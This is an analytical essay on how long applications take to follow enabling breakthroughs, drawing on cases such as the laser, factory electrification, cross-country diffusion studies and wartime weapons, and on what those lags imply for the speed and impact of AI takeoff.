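# How quickly applications follow enabling breakthroughs, and what this implies for AI takeoff

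## What is being measured, and why does it matter for AI?

The application lag is the time from a breakthrough to its use. Physicians were using X-rays within weeks of the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen's announcement of them at the end of 1895, while electric power took decades to change how factories worked. The lag matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers expect AI systems to pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. How soon such systems would then change economies, armies and daily life depends partly on how soon people could put them to use.

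### Four milestones

Two people can give very different lags for the same technology without disagreeing about a single fact, because they start and stop the clock at different events. Four milestones keep those events apart:

- The *enabling breakthrough* is the discovery or invention that removes the last obstacle of principle to a new kind of application.
- The *first working version* is the first device or system that performs the new function at all, however badly.
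- The *first practical use* is the first use for a real purpose outside a test. For weapons, it is the first use by forces in the field.
- *Widespread use* is use by a large share of those who could benefit. Any claim about it has to state the share, since a tenth of households and nine tenths of households are very different thresholds.

An application lag is the time from the enabling breakthrough to one of the three later milestones, and a figure in years means little unless we know which milestone it refers to. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among users after its first practical use.

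In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) argued that the first version of a major technology almost always has very little practical value. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to carry a message as long as a couple of tweets, and it failed completely after three weeks. The earliest equipment for purifying penicillin yielded too little of the drug, and the first patient died. Korzekwa's explanation is that inventors racing to a milestone improve the one quality they need to reach it and neglect the others. The clearest exception Korzekwa knew of was the atomic bomb, whose designers had to solve many practical problems before the first test. Korzekwa drew these impressions from cases that people had proposed as likely sudden jumps, and gave about a 50% chance that at least one of the essay's four patterns is mostly wrong.

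### The laser, by several clocks

A laser depends on stimulated emission, in which light striking an excited atom causes it to emit more, identical light. Albert Einstein proposed the effect in 1916, according to *Short history of laser development* (2010), or in 1917, according to *Laser therapy* by DeBoer, Smith and Blumenkranz. For decades physicists thought it had little practical importance. In ordinary matter, fewer atoms are in high energy states than in low ones, so a beam passing through loses more light than it gains.

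In 1954 Charles Townes and a student, James Gordon, got around this by using microwaves. They sent excited ammonia molecules into a resonant cavity and produced a steady signal with a device that became known as the maser. Townes and Arthur Schawlow published a detailed proposal for an optical version in December 1958, but it left open which material to use and how to excite it. Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories settled both on May 16, 1960, with a small ruby rod inside the coil of a photographic flashlamp, although Schawlow had already decided that ruby would not work.

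Eighteen months later, on November 22, 1961, the ophthalmologist Charles Campbell used a ruby laser to treat a patient in New York for a detached retina. Eye doctors were already doing this operation with 1,000-watt arc lamps, so they had a procedure to start from, though they had to adapt it to pulses lasting milliseconds instead of a full second.

Laser-guided bombs took longer. *The Laser-Guided Bomb* (deLeon, 1974), a RAND Corporation case history, begins with US Army research in 1962. The researchers found that a guidance system could home in on laser light reflected from a target. In May 1968 the Air Force moved its trials of a laser-guided bomb to Southeast Asia. The table gives the lag for each choice of start and end.

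| Clock starts at | To the first laser (May 1960) | To the first eye patient (November 1961) | To the bomb's combat evaluation (1968) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulated emission proposed (1917) | 43 years | 44 years | 51 years |
| First maser (1954) | 6 years | 7 years | 14 years |
| First laser (May 1960) | – | 18 months | 8 years |

Every figure in the table is correct, but not all of them measure an application lag. Einstein's 1917 proposal left a problem of principle unsolved, so it is too early a starting point. The maser is a better starting point for the laser, because it showed that stimulated emission could sustain a coherent output. That lag ends with the first working laser in 1960. For eye surgery and guided bombs, the laser is the enabling breakthrough. The same event can therefore end one lag and begin another, so a history that doesn't specify the application can give almost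 any figure for the lag.

Eye surgery was also the laser's quickest application. Maiman named communications as a likely use at the press conference of July 1960, but a semiconductor laser that could run continuously at room temperature arrived only about ten years later. The first ones lasted between seconds and hours. Bell Labs then worked for seven years before it could report lasers with an average life of more than a century, estimated from accelerated ageing tests. Other expected uses missed their predicted dates. In 1962, for example, market analysts predicted that lasers would beam power from the ground to satellites by 1965. An application that never arrives has no lag to record, so averages that include only successes make technology look faster than it was.

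### What fills the time

The lag between a breakthrough and its use has four stages, in which people design the application, build the means of producing it, test it, and persuade or train users to adopt it. Any stage can slow a technology down, and the remedies differ. For example, more engineers will not help much if users are waiting for proof of safety.

The stages can overlap, as design, production, testing and use all did here. The Air Force ordered test bombs from two competing firms in November 1965, nine from Texas Instruments for $264,000 and five from Autonetics for $442,000. In January 1968 it approved $4.7 million for 293 guidance kits, months before the trials in Southeast Asia began. During the tests of the Texas Instruments design, engineers moved the control fins from the tail to the front. According to deLeon, the Air Force finished its worldwide qualification tests only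 after it had deployed the weapon. Production was also a small job for a new weapon, because the kit fitted bombs that the Air Force already had. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Getting Closer* describes the main model as a guidance system added to a conventional 2,000-pound bomb, and dates the heavy use against North Vietnam's bridges to 1972, four years after the first combat evaluation.

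Some steps depend on earlier ones, however urgent the work is. Nobody can test a device before a version of it exists, and users cannot adopt more units than factories make. Steps can still overlap, which saves time but can cause waste or danger. Producers can build a factory before the design is final, at the risk of building the wrong one, and an armed force at war may accept a half-tested weapon where a medical regulator would refuse a half-tested drug.

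Once the computers are in place, software has almost no production stage, since a copy costs next to nothing. But in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that even software typically takes 20 years or more to reach use at scale, because some firms wait to see how others fare and some do not want to change how they work. His example is the operating system Linux, begun in 1991 and adopted by Microsoft in 2012. Brooks relies on chosen cases without a count, and the date when one reluctant competitor adopted Linux is a late endpoint for measuring the lag. Still, the example shows that when copying is free, we should look for delays among the users.

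### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished three speeds. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, set out Bostrom's reasoning in *Superintelligence 6*. It rests on one relation:

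rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom rates the recalcitrance of human organisations as high, for example, because vast effort makes the world only a couple of percent more productive each year.

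As Grace notes, the relation is true by definition, so the pattern of growth depends on how the two quantities change. If recalcitrance stays constant, a fixed team of human researchers improves the system by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance is still constant but the system does the research itself, with effort proportional to its intelligence, its rate of improvement is also proportional to its intelligence, so growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls at the same time, growth is faster than exponential. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and the system again improves by the same amount each year.

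Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which a system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. Grace illustrates how far off that point can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is far too weak to matter until the product does a large part of its maker's work.

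### Overhang and the last missing piece

Recalcitrance could also drop suddenly if there is an overhang, a stock of unused resources or designs that people can exploit at once when a missing piece arrives. The kind most often discussed in AI is hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes it as a situation where enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time someone writes the software. Many such systems would then be running soon after the first. Bostrom also describes a content overhang, in which a machine that learned to read could take in what humanity has already written.

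Bostrom's most dramatic case is an AI project that lacks only one key insight. If programmers have everything else ready but that insight eludes them for years, then on the day someone finds it the AI might "leapfrog from below to radically above human level", as all the progress held back by the missing idea arrives at once. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* quotes this claim in order to reject it.

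Grace objects that this is conceivable but seems to happen rarely at a large scale. The argument would also apply to any unfinished project, not just to intelligence. Grace doubted the hardware and content overhangs for a different reason. If more computers or more reading would help a machine below human level, its developers would use them before it reached that level, leaving little unused by then. Developers have since done much as Grace expected with content, training language models on a large part of the internet long before anyone called them human-level. One participant in the reading group replied that a system might be unable to use such resources at all until it reached some threshold, and then use them fully. That is possible, but it explains a sudden jump in ability by assuming one.

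Later work broadly supports Grace's claim that large jumps are rare. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress at the previous rate in one step. The search favoured trends where people already suspected a jump, so the share among all technologies is probably lower. One of the ten looks rather like an overhang. Aeroplanes got faster for years before they had the range to cross the Atlantic non-stop, so the first flight to do so, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. But the aircraft crash-landed in Ireland and was a long way from providing a passenger service, so the jump in the record did not immediately change ordinary travel.

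AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* separately searched several hundred graphs for cases where an outside event paused a technology and rapid catch-up followed. It found no good example. The nearest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 and climbed steeply from 1963, when drivers first broke it with jet engines developed for aircraft. Optical fibre is a closer parallel to Bostrom's case, which concerns a technical obstacle rather than an outside pause. One generation of cables needed three changes at once, and progress stalled until engineers had all three. Performance then rose quickly back to the old trend, but not far above it.

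### From ability to effect

Bostrom's three speeds describe what AI systems can do, while other definitions also include what people do with them. The Global Priorities Project, a policy research group, counted takeoff as complete either when AI far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas or when AI does almost all economically productive work. Those two endpoints could be years apart, and the time between them is an application lag. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes them as capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff, and notes that bottlenecks and decisions about deployment affect impact takeoff much more.

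A more capable AI changes the world only when someone applies it or when it acts on the world itself. The lag between a breakthrough and its applications therefore affects how much warning people get. If the lag is long, governments and firms can watch clumsy early versions at work and prepare for better ones. But if abilities grow quickly inside laboratories while applications arrive slowly, unused abilities accumulate, and the public sees little change and may conclude that little is happening.

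The lag also affects who gains power. A lead is the time by which one developer or country reaches a capability before the next. Suppose the lead is six months and equipping an army with the new capability takes ten years at a steady pace. The leader is then only a twentieth of the way through when the rival begins. If the job takes six months instead, the leader has finished by the time the rival starts, so the same lead has more military value. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) makes a related point about copying. Software costs little to copy, but a new audio player usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. Rapid copying gives a new system's owner a large advantage only if the system is far better than what others are already running.

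The use of AI in AI research feeds back directly into Bostrom's relation. AI adds to optimization power only to the extent that developers use it for that research, so the lag in adopting it at the laboratories helps set the speed of takeoff. The lags in hospitals, factories and armies determine how soon everyone else feels the result.

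## How long have applications usually taken?

Major technologies have usually taken decades to be applied. In studies that cover many technologies, the average time between an invention and its adoption in a given country is a little over 40 years. Energy technologies typically took about 30 years to come into wide use in a leading market. Individual cases range from a few years to well over a century. Newer technologies seem to spread faster, although some of the apparent speedup comes from how researchers count.

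### From ingredients to a first working version

An invention can be possible for a long time before anyone makes it. In 2026 Brian Potter, who writes the engineering newsletter *Construction Physics*, used an AI model to estimate when each of 166 inventions appeared and the earliest date it plausibly could have. About 64% appeared within 50 years of the earliest plausible date, and the rest took longer, in some cases centuries.

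The earliest plausible dates are the least certain part of this analysis, because they are estimates of what could have happened, which can't be looked up. They could be wrong in either direction. Histories of technology tend to explain an invention by whatever came just before it, so a model that learned from them may place the earliest date too close to the real one. But a model can also overlook an ingredient that people now take for granted. James Watt's steam engine, for example, needed accurately bored cylinders, and overlooking this would make the earliest date too early and the delay too long. The broad pattern, in which most inventions come within two generations and some take far longer, would hold despite many such errors, though the exact figure of 64% might change.

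The first working version of an invention is seldom good enough for practical use, but another pattern Korzekwa identifies is that improvement then comes quickly. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 carried about one word every ten minutes, while its 1866 successor carried about eight words a minute, some 80 times as fast. The qualities that inventors neglected while getting a first version to work should be the easiest to improve afterwards, so a useful version may follow a poor first one by only a few years.

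### From research to product

In the 1960s, two US government agencies funded studies of how research turns into technology that reached opposite conclusions. The Department of Defense's Project Hindsight traced 20 weapon systems back to the research behind them. Its teams identified about 700 contributions and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Nearly all of the science had a military or commercial purpose. Research without a practical aim made up only 0.3% of the contributions.

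The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned the other study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES, 1968). TRACES examined the history of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder and the electron microscope. About 70% of the key events it identified came from research with no practical mission.

Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each team looked. Hindsight went back about 20 years and TRACES about 50. In the TRACES cases, research without a practical aim was most frequent between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, so a 20-year search would have missed the peak. Similarly, a 20-year search back from the laser-guided bomb's combat evaluation in 1968 would find the maser of 1954 but not Einstein's proposal of 1917. The choice of cases mattered too, since weapons and medicines may draw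 on different kinds of research. Each result also happened to suit the agency that funded the study.

For the 1991 article *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 76 large American firms in seven industries about the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The firms estimated that without recent academic research, they would have developed about a tenth of these substantially later or not at all. For that tenth, an average of about seven years passed between the academic finding and the first commercial introduction.

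Mansfield's seven-year average isn't directly comparable to the decades in TRACES, because he counted only research that came within 15 years of the product. That cutoff excluded all longer lags, so his survey is evidence mainly about the faster links between universities and industry.

### From invention to use around the world

The widest evidence comes from economic research on why some countries are richer than others. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The working version (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) gave an average of 47 years and a median of 35.

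This lag ends when a country starts to use a technology, which may be long before most of its people have it. It is an average over countries, so the last to adopt count as much as the first. The lag in a technology's leading market is likely to be much shorter.

Historical records rarely give the year of first use, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the shape of later growth. In their model, better versions of a technology keep appearing. Each new version adds a lot to a country's use of the technology when few versions are available there, and less when there are many. Once the economists have allowed for national income and a steady trend, what remains of the logarithm of use rises in proportion to

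ln(*t* − *T*)

where *t* is the current year and *T* is the year of adoption. The slope of this curve is proportional to 1/(*t* − *T*), so it is five times as steep ten years after adoption as it is after fifty. If growth is still slowing sharply in one country and has settled down in another, the first country probably adopted later.

Comin and Hobijn illustrate their method with steam and motor ships, measured by tonnage, whose invention they date to an American patent of 1788. The method gives adoption years of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria, which are lags of 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. These estimates are rough. Japanese companies, for example, were running steamships well before 1901. The model fits Japan badly, partly because the Second World War destroyed most of the country's merchant fleet. Almost a third of the country-technology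 pairs with enough data gave implausible results, placing adoption more than ten years before the invention. Comin and Hobijn dropped those and based their results on 836 pairs.

Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in adoption lags, about three times as much as differences between countries, which explained 18%.

Later studies extended the method. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017) found an average lag of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries, ranging from 6 years for the internet to 130 for the mechanical spindles used in spinning. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, added renewable energy, electric cars and mobile networks, and found an average of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. The three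 averages are close, but they are not independent confirmations, because all three studies draw on the same historical database and infer adoption dates in much the same way.

Comin and Mestieri also measured separately when a technology arrives in a country and how intensively the country then uses it. Late arrival shifts the growth curve to the right, while light use shifts it down. Over two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed for arrival but widened for use. Adjusted for income, the average non-Western country used a technology about 47% as intensively as Western countries did, and cars about 27% as intensively. A technology can therefore reach its first users in a country quickly and still take a very long time to reach everyone else.

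### From first use to widespread use

Within a single market, diffusion often follows an S-shaped curve. Use grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as few people remain to adopt. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest in 1957. In the form that Fink and colleagues give, with simpler letters,

share of users = *L* / (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *bt*))

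Here *L* is the share that eventually adopts, *a* fixes the starting date and *b* is the speed of adoption. Suppose everyone eventually adopts and *b* is 0.2 a year. Going from 1% to 10% then takes 12 years, from 10% to 50% takes 11, and from 50% to 90% takes another 11. A product that still looks marginal at 10% may therefore be about halfway through the time it takes to go from 1% to a majority. The choice of threshold can also change the measured lag by a decade or more for the same technology.

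In 1961, Mansfield applied similar curves to companies' adoption of twelve innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railways. After the first firm introduced an innovation, it took between about one and 15 years for half of the major firms to follow, with an average of 7.8 years. For several innovations, the last major firms took 20 years or more. These large companies could see a competitor using the equipment, so lack of awareness alone doesn't explain the delay.

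In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) followed 13 energy and consumer technologies from invention to widespread use. They counted the years from the first laboratory test of a prototype, or its equivalent, until use first reached 20% of its peak, usually in one leading country. They measured use by the number of units or, for power plants, by installed capacity. The median was 32 years, with a range from 20 years for the liquid-crystal television to 69 for the car.

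The median time from invention to sale was 18 years, as was the median time from sale to widespread use, but the split varied widely between technologies. Compact fluorescent light bulbs went on sale about 5 years after their invention and took another 27 to become widespread in Britain. Solar panels in Germany took 37 years to reach the market and 18 more to become widespread. Electricity generation technologies took a median of 43 years overall, compared with 27 for the other products. Products that replaced an existing one took a median of 27 years and those that created a new market took 35.5, but the groups had only five and four products, so the difference is only suggestive.

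The 69-year lag for the car depends heavily on how adoption is measured. Gross and colleagues compared the number of American household vehicles each year with the 2014 peak of 258 million, and the number reached 20% of that peak in 1954. Most American families already owned a car by then, but population and income kept growing, which raised the peak and moved the 20% mark to a later year. Measuring the share of households with a car would have given a much shorter lag.

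### How electric power changed the factory

A technology may even be widely owned before it delivers its main benefit. The best-known account of such a delay is economic historian Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Economists at the time were puzzled that computers had done so little for measured productivity, and David pointed out that electric power had once looked equally disappointing.

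In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long iron shaft that ran under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. The shaft had to turn whenever any machine was in use. Owners put the machines where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors. The buildings had to be strong enough to carry the heavy equipment. A repair to one part of the system could stop everything connected to it.

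Thomas Edison opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882. The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the existing shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the work much as it had been. Engineers then began to divide the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. A group could now stop without halting the rest of the plant, but the machines were still laid out along the shafts.

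The larger gains came when manufacturers gave every machine its own motor. A machine then drew power only while it was working. Without overhead shafts, owners could build lighter, single-story factories, let in daylight through the roof, and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also move or repair one machine while the others ran. But to get all of this, a firm usually needed a new building and people who knew how to design and run one.

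Many owners had good reason to wait, since their steam-powered plants still worked and scrapping them would have brought only a modest saving in fuel. Electricity from central stations also didn't become much cheaper until the 1910s. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share didn't pass half until around 1920, almost four decades after Edison's stations opened. Productivity growth in manufacturing then rose sharply. David attributed about half of the acceleration in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors.

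The date of the first electric motor in a factory leaves out nearly all of this history. The motor needed new buildings, cheap electricity and experienced engineers, and each took years to provide. The case shows that replacing one part of an old system can bring only small gains for decades, until people rebuild the system around the new part. David did not claim that every technology has to follow the same timetable.

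### Are the lags getting shorter?

WIPO introduced its *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* by contrasting the telegraph, which took decades to spread worldwide after the 1840s, with ChatGPT, which it says reached 100 million users in a month. The two figures measure the time to different endpoints. The telegraph had to reach most of the world's countries over new wires, while ChatGPT had to attract users who already had a device connected to the internet.

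The cross-country studies provide better evidence for a speed-up. In Comin and Hobijn's data, the average lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Fink and colleagues found that lags fell by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, or about two thirds over a century. But both trends include recent technologies, for which the method has a built-in bias called truncation.

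Adoption lags can appear to shrink even when they haven't changed, because researchers have had less time to observe newer technologies. In 2020, researchers could not record a lag of more than 30 years for a technology invented in 1990, because a country that will adopt it in 2035 had not yet done so. If adoption dates were always spread evenly over the 80 years after a technology's invention, the true average lag would be 40 years. Researchers in 2020 would correctly find that average for a technology from 1900, because every country would have adopted it. For the one from 1990, they would see only the countries that adopted within 30 years and find an average of 15.

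The real data show signs of this. Comin and Hobijn's records end in 2003, and they included a country only if it had more than ten yearly observations of a technology, so it had to have the technology by about 1993. They date the personal computer to 1973 and the internet to 1983, so the longest lags they could find were about 20 years for personal computers and 10 for the internet. Comin and Mestieri used the same database and estimated that the slowest tenth of countries took at least 17 years to adopt personal computers and at least 9 to adopt the internet. Those figures are so close to the limits that slower countries are probably missing.

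Truncation is mostly not a problem for older technologies, because researchers have watched them for long enough. In Comin and Mestieri's estimates, steamships had an average lag of 110 years, and the telephone, which dates from 1876, had one of 49. The slowest tenth of countries took at least 92 years to get the telephone, but the records cover well over a century and could have captured longer lags, so truncation cannot explain the fall from 110 years to 49. A steelmaking furnace that uses pure oxygen, dated to 1950, had an average lag of only 13 years, and the slowest tenth of countries took at least 24. Those lags are also well within the period the data cover, although the estimate comes from just 36 countries, many of which already made steel.

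Another problem is that Fink and colleagues did not start counting from the same stage for each of the most recent technologies.

| Technology | Event that starts the clock | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Silicon cell at Bell Labs, 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 years |
| Wind power | First reliable multi-megawatt turbine, 1978 | 23 years |
| 2G mobile networks | Launch in Finland, 1991 | 8 years |
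| 3G mobile networks | Public launch in Japan, 2001 | 7 years |
| 4G mobile networks | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 years |

The lag for solar power includes decades of development after a laboratory result, while the lag for mobile networks starts at the first commercial service, when engineers had already agreed the standards and built the equipment. The network figures also count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. Each generation could share masts and customers with the one before. Two years for 4G is a fair estimate of how fast an upgrade reaches a country that has been waiting for it, but it is weak evidence of how long a new kind of technology takes.

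The paper's abstract gives a different impression, with lags falling from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones. But the only post-2000 technologies are 3G and 4G, whose lags average 7 and 2 years. Fink and colleagues also report that lags have fallen faster since 1990, by 5.7% a year. That result depends entirely on the three mobile networks, with 12 observations from advanced economies.

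The bias takes another form in Gross and colleagues' study of 13 technologies. For products that were still spreading, they used the latest total in place of the unknown peak, which, as they note, makes the 20% mark come too early. The car shows how large the error can be. An analyst in 1954 would have taken that year's 53 million vehicles as the peak and put the 20% mark at about 11 million, a total reached in the early 1920s. The lag would have come out roughly 30 years shorter. The LED light had not reached the 20% mark when they wrote, but their figures include it at 24 years. If it took longer than the fluorescent bulb, the median for the 13 would rise from 32 years to as much as 39.

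Studies of technologies that have finished spreading avoid this bias. Examples include the twelve industrial innovations Mansfield studied, which the major firms had finished adopting, and the electrification of American factories. Researchers can also correct for truncation by observing every technology for the same number of years, or by counting countries that have not yet adopted a technology as still waiting. With the second method, they can calculate the median wait once half the countries have adopted.

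I think the speed-up is real. The safest estimate is that the time for a technology to reach a typical country fell from over a hundred years in the late 18th century to about fifty in the early 20th, and it has probably fallen further since. How much further is uncertain, because the newest technologies, which we would need to measure this, have the shortest records.

### The technologies that never arrived

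All these samples consist mainly of successes. Comin and Mestieri chose their 25 technologies from a database of 104 because they had good records in both rich and poor countries, and a technology that few countries adopted would not have such records. Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failures. Hindsight began with weapons that the armed forces had acquired. Potter's list contains inventions that someone eventually made, so it cannot include an idea that has been possible for 200 years but nobody has tried.

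This survivorship bias matters most when a breakthrough is new and no one knows how it will turn out. Suppose people expect an application from each of ten breakthroughs. Six lead to one, after 10, 20, 25, 35, 40 and 50 years, and four never do. A historian who studies only the six finds that both the average and the median are 30 years. Including the four failures, whose waits never end, raises the median to 45 years and leaves the average undefined.

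Failure can also be hard to tell from delay. AT&T began selling a video telephone service, the Picturephone, in Pittsburgh in 1970 and found few customers. A study of application lags in 1990 would have left out video calling as a failure. Video calls became common decades after the Picturephone, over the internet and on devices people had bought for other reasons, so a study today could record a very long lag instead.

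The samples may also be biased towards long delays, because they favour famous technologies such as railways and electricity, which needed expensive networks before most people could use them. Historians seldom record small improvements to existing products, many of which reach users within a year or two. The 40-year average therefore describes large technologies that succeeded, across rich and poor countries combined. It would overestimate the delay for a software update, and it is too optimistic for a breakthrough that may never find a use.

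## How quickly have breakthroughs become weapons?

In the nine cases below, the time from a breakthrough to its first use by forces in the field ranges from about one year to more than eighteen. The median is 94 months, or nearly eight years. All nine are well-known successes, so the median is only a rough guide to weapons in general.

When the breakthrough was itself a working device, such as the laser, "first working version" means the first device that did the military job. The last column shows the number of calendar months from the breakthrough to the first use in the field.

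| Case | Breakthrough | First working version | First use in the field | Large-scale use | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavity magnetron in ship radar | Magnetron runs in Birmingham, February 1940 | Experimental radar, August 1940 | British convoy escorts, 1941 | More than 200 British ships by mid-1942 | 13–21 |
| Radio proximity fuze | British design, May 1940 | Shell fuze works in half of trials, January 1942 | USS *Helena*, January 1943 | Defence of Britain and land war in Europe, 1944 | 32 |
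| Satellite navigation | Radio tracking of Sputnik, October 1957 | Transit 1B satellite, April 1960 | US Navy, 1964 | Gulf War, 1991 | about 75 |
| Fission bomb | Discovery of fission, December 1938 | Trinity test, July 1945 | Hiroshima, August 1945 | None in war; over 1,000 US warheads by the mid-1950s | 80 |
| Powered aeroplane | Wright brothers' flight, December 1903 | US Army accepts its first aeroplane, August 1909 | Italian reconnaissance in Libya, October 1911 | First World War, 1914–18 | 94 |
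| Laser-guided bomb | First laser, May 1960 | Test drops, mid-1960s | Southeast Asia, May 1968 | North Vietnam, 1972 | 96 |
| Jet fighter | Frank Whittle's patent application, January 1930 | First jet flight, August 1939 | German and British jets, July 1944 | Korean War, 1950–53 | 174 |
| Naval radio | Heinrich Hertz demonstrates radio waves, 1888 | Trials at sea, late 1890s | Russo-Japanese War, 1904 | Royal Navy's worldwide network, 1914 | about 190 |
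| Liquid-fuelled rocket | Robert Goddard's first flight, March 1926 | German V-2 flies, October 1942 | Attacks on Paris and London, September 1944 | Over 3,000 launched by March 1945 | 222 |

The dates for naval radio come from *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023), a study of how electricity changed armed forces. British warships had already used wireless in a blockade during the Boer War in 1900, which would cut that lag to about 12 years.

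### A new part for an existing radar

Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. The width of its beam, in degrees, is roughly

70 × wavelength / antenna width

A radar antenna must be more than ten metres wide to produce a 10-degree beam at a wavelength of 1.5 metres, close to what British warships were using in 1940. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a 70-centimetre antenna is enough, and it fits on a small escort ship. But no available transmitter was powerful enough at such short wavelengths.

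The cavity magnetron solved this problem. It is a vacuum tube in which electrons sweep past cavities cut into a copper block and set up strong radio waves in them. John Randall and Harry Boot first ran theirs at the University of Birmingham on February 21, 1940, and got about 400 watts at a wavelength of just under 10 centimetres. Within months, engineers at the General Electric Company in Britain had a version suitable for production. The Royal Navy fitted a magnetron radar to the corvette HMS *Orchis* in March 1941, and in November another corvette used one to find and sink a German submarine. The table's range of 13 to 21 months counts from the first run to each of these two events.

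The Navy already had radar sets and trained operators, and it urgently needed a better beam, so it could adopt the magnetron quickly. Soviet engineers had built a similar tube in the 1930s, and counting from their work would make the lag several years longer.

The proximity fuze took longer because it had to survive being fired from a gun. It is a small radio in the nose of a shell that sets off the explosive when it detects waves reflected from a nearby target. The British had a workable circuit in 1940, but its glass tubes had to withstand about 20,000 times the force of gravity. American engineers spent most of the next two years making the tubes strong enough, and factories had made about 22 million fuzes by the end of the war.

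### The fission bomb

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei split into two roughly equal pieces when hit by neutrons. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated that each split released a great deal of energy. Other physicists soon found that it also released neutrons, which could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, notes that Enrico Fermi had split uranium in 1934 without realising it, so the lag between discovery and weapon could easily have begun four years earlier, in peacetime.

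For the first three years the American effort was small. The Army and Navy offered no money when scientists approached them, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. President Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee in October 1939, and in February 1940 it made its first grant, $6,000 for experiments with uranium and graphite. University scientists did most of the work, paid mainly by private foundations.

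The main obstacle was getting uranium-235, the kind of uranium that splits readily. Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, and it is chemically identical to the rest, so the only way to separate it was to exploit a weight difference of about 1%. In 1940, a single laboratory spectrometer would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. In July 1941, a British committee code-named MAUD estimated that a bomb needed about ten kilograms, which would have taken one such spectrometer 270 million years to separate.

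Britain's MAUD report nevertheless concluded that factories could do the job, and that a bomb small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in about two years. American reviewers had just told their own government not to expect one before 1945. The MAUD report, which had a specific plan, did more to persuade Washington, although the American date turned out to be right. Roosevelt approved the project in January 1942, 37 months after the discovery of fission. By that spring, Gosling writes, the project had "plenty of money, but too little time".

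The large effort took up the remaining 42 months before the first test. Its leaders saved time by starting each stage before the previous one had finished. In November 1942 they decided to skip pilot plants and build full-sized factories, three weeks before Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Builders started work on a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in February 1943, two months before design of the bomb began at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. The project employed more than 130,000 people, according to the National Park Service.

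The designers' one serious setback came in July 1944, when they found that their planned plutonium bomb, which used a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another, would not work. They reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides, and tested an implosion device at the Trinity site on July 16, 1945. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima three weeks later used the simpler gun method and had not been fully tested before the attack.

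The Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Oak Ridge, which mainly enriched uranium, cost $1.19 billion, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, cost $390 million. Together, these two producers of fissile material cost about 21 times as much as Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, which cost $74 million. In November 1941, American reviewers had expected that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million.

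The historian Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that nearly three quarters of the money went on building plants rather than operating them, and concludes that the bomb was arguably more an industrial project than a scientific one. This fairly describes the costs, but work that takes a small share of the money can still delay the whole project. If Los Alamos had not solved implosion, Hanford's plutonium would have been useless in a bomb in the summer of 1945.

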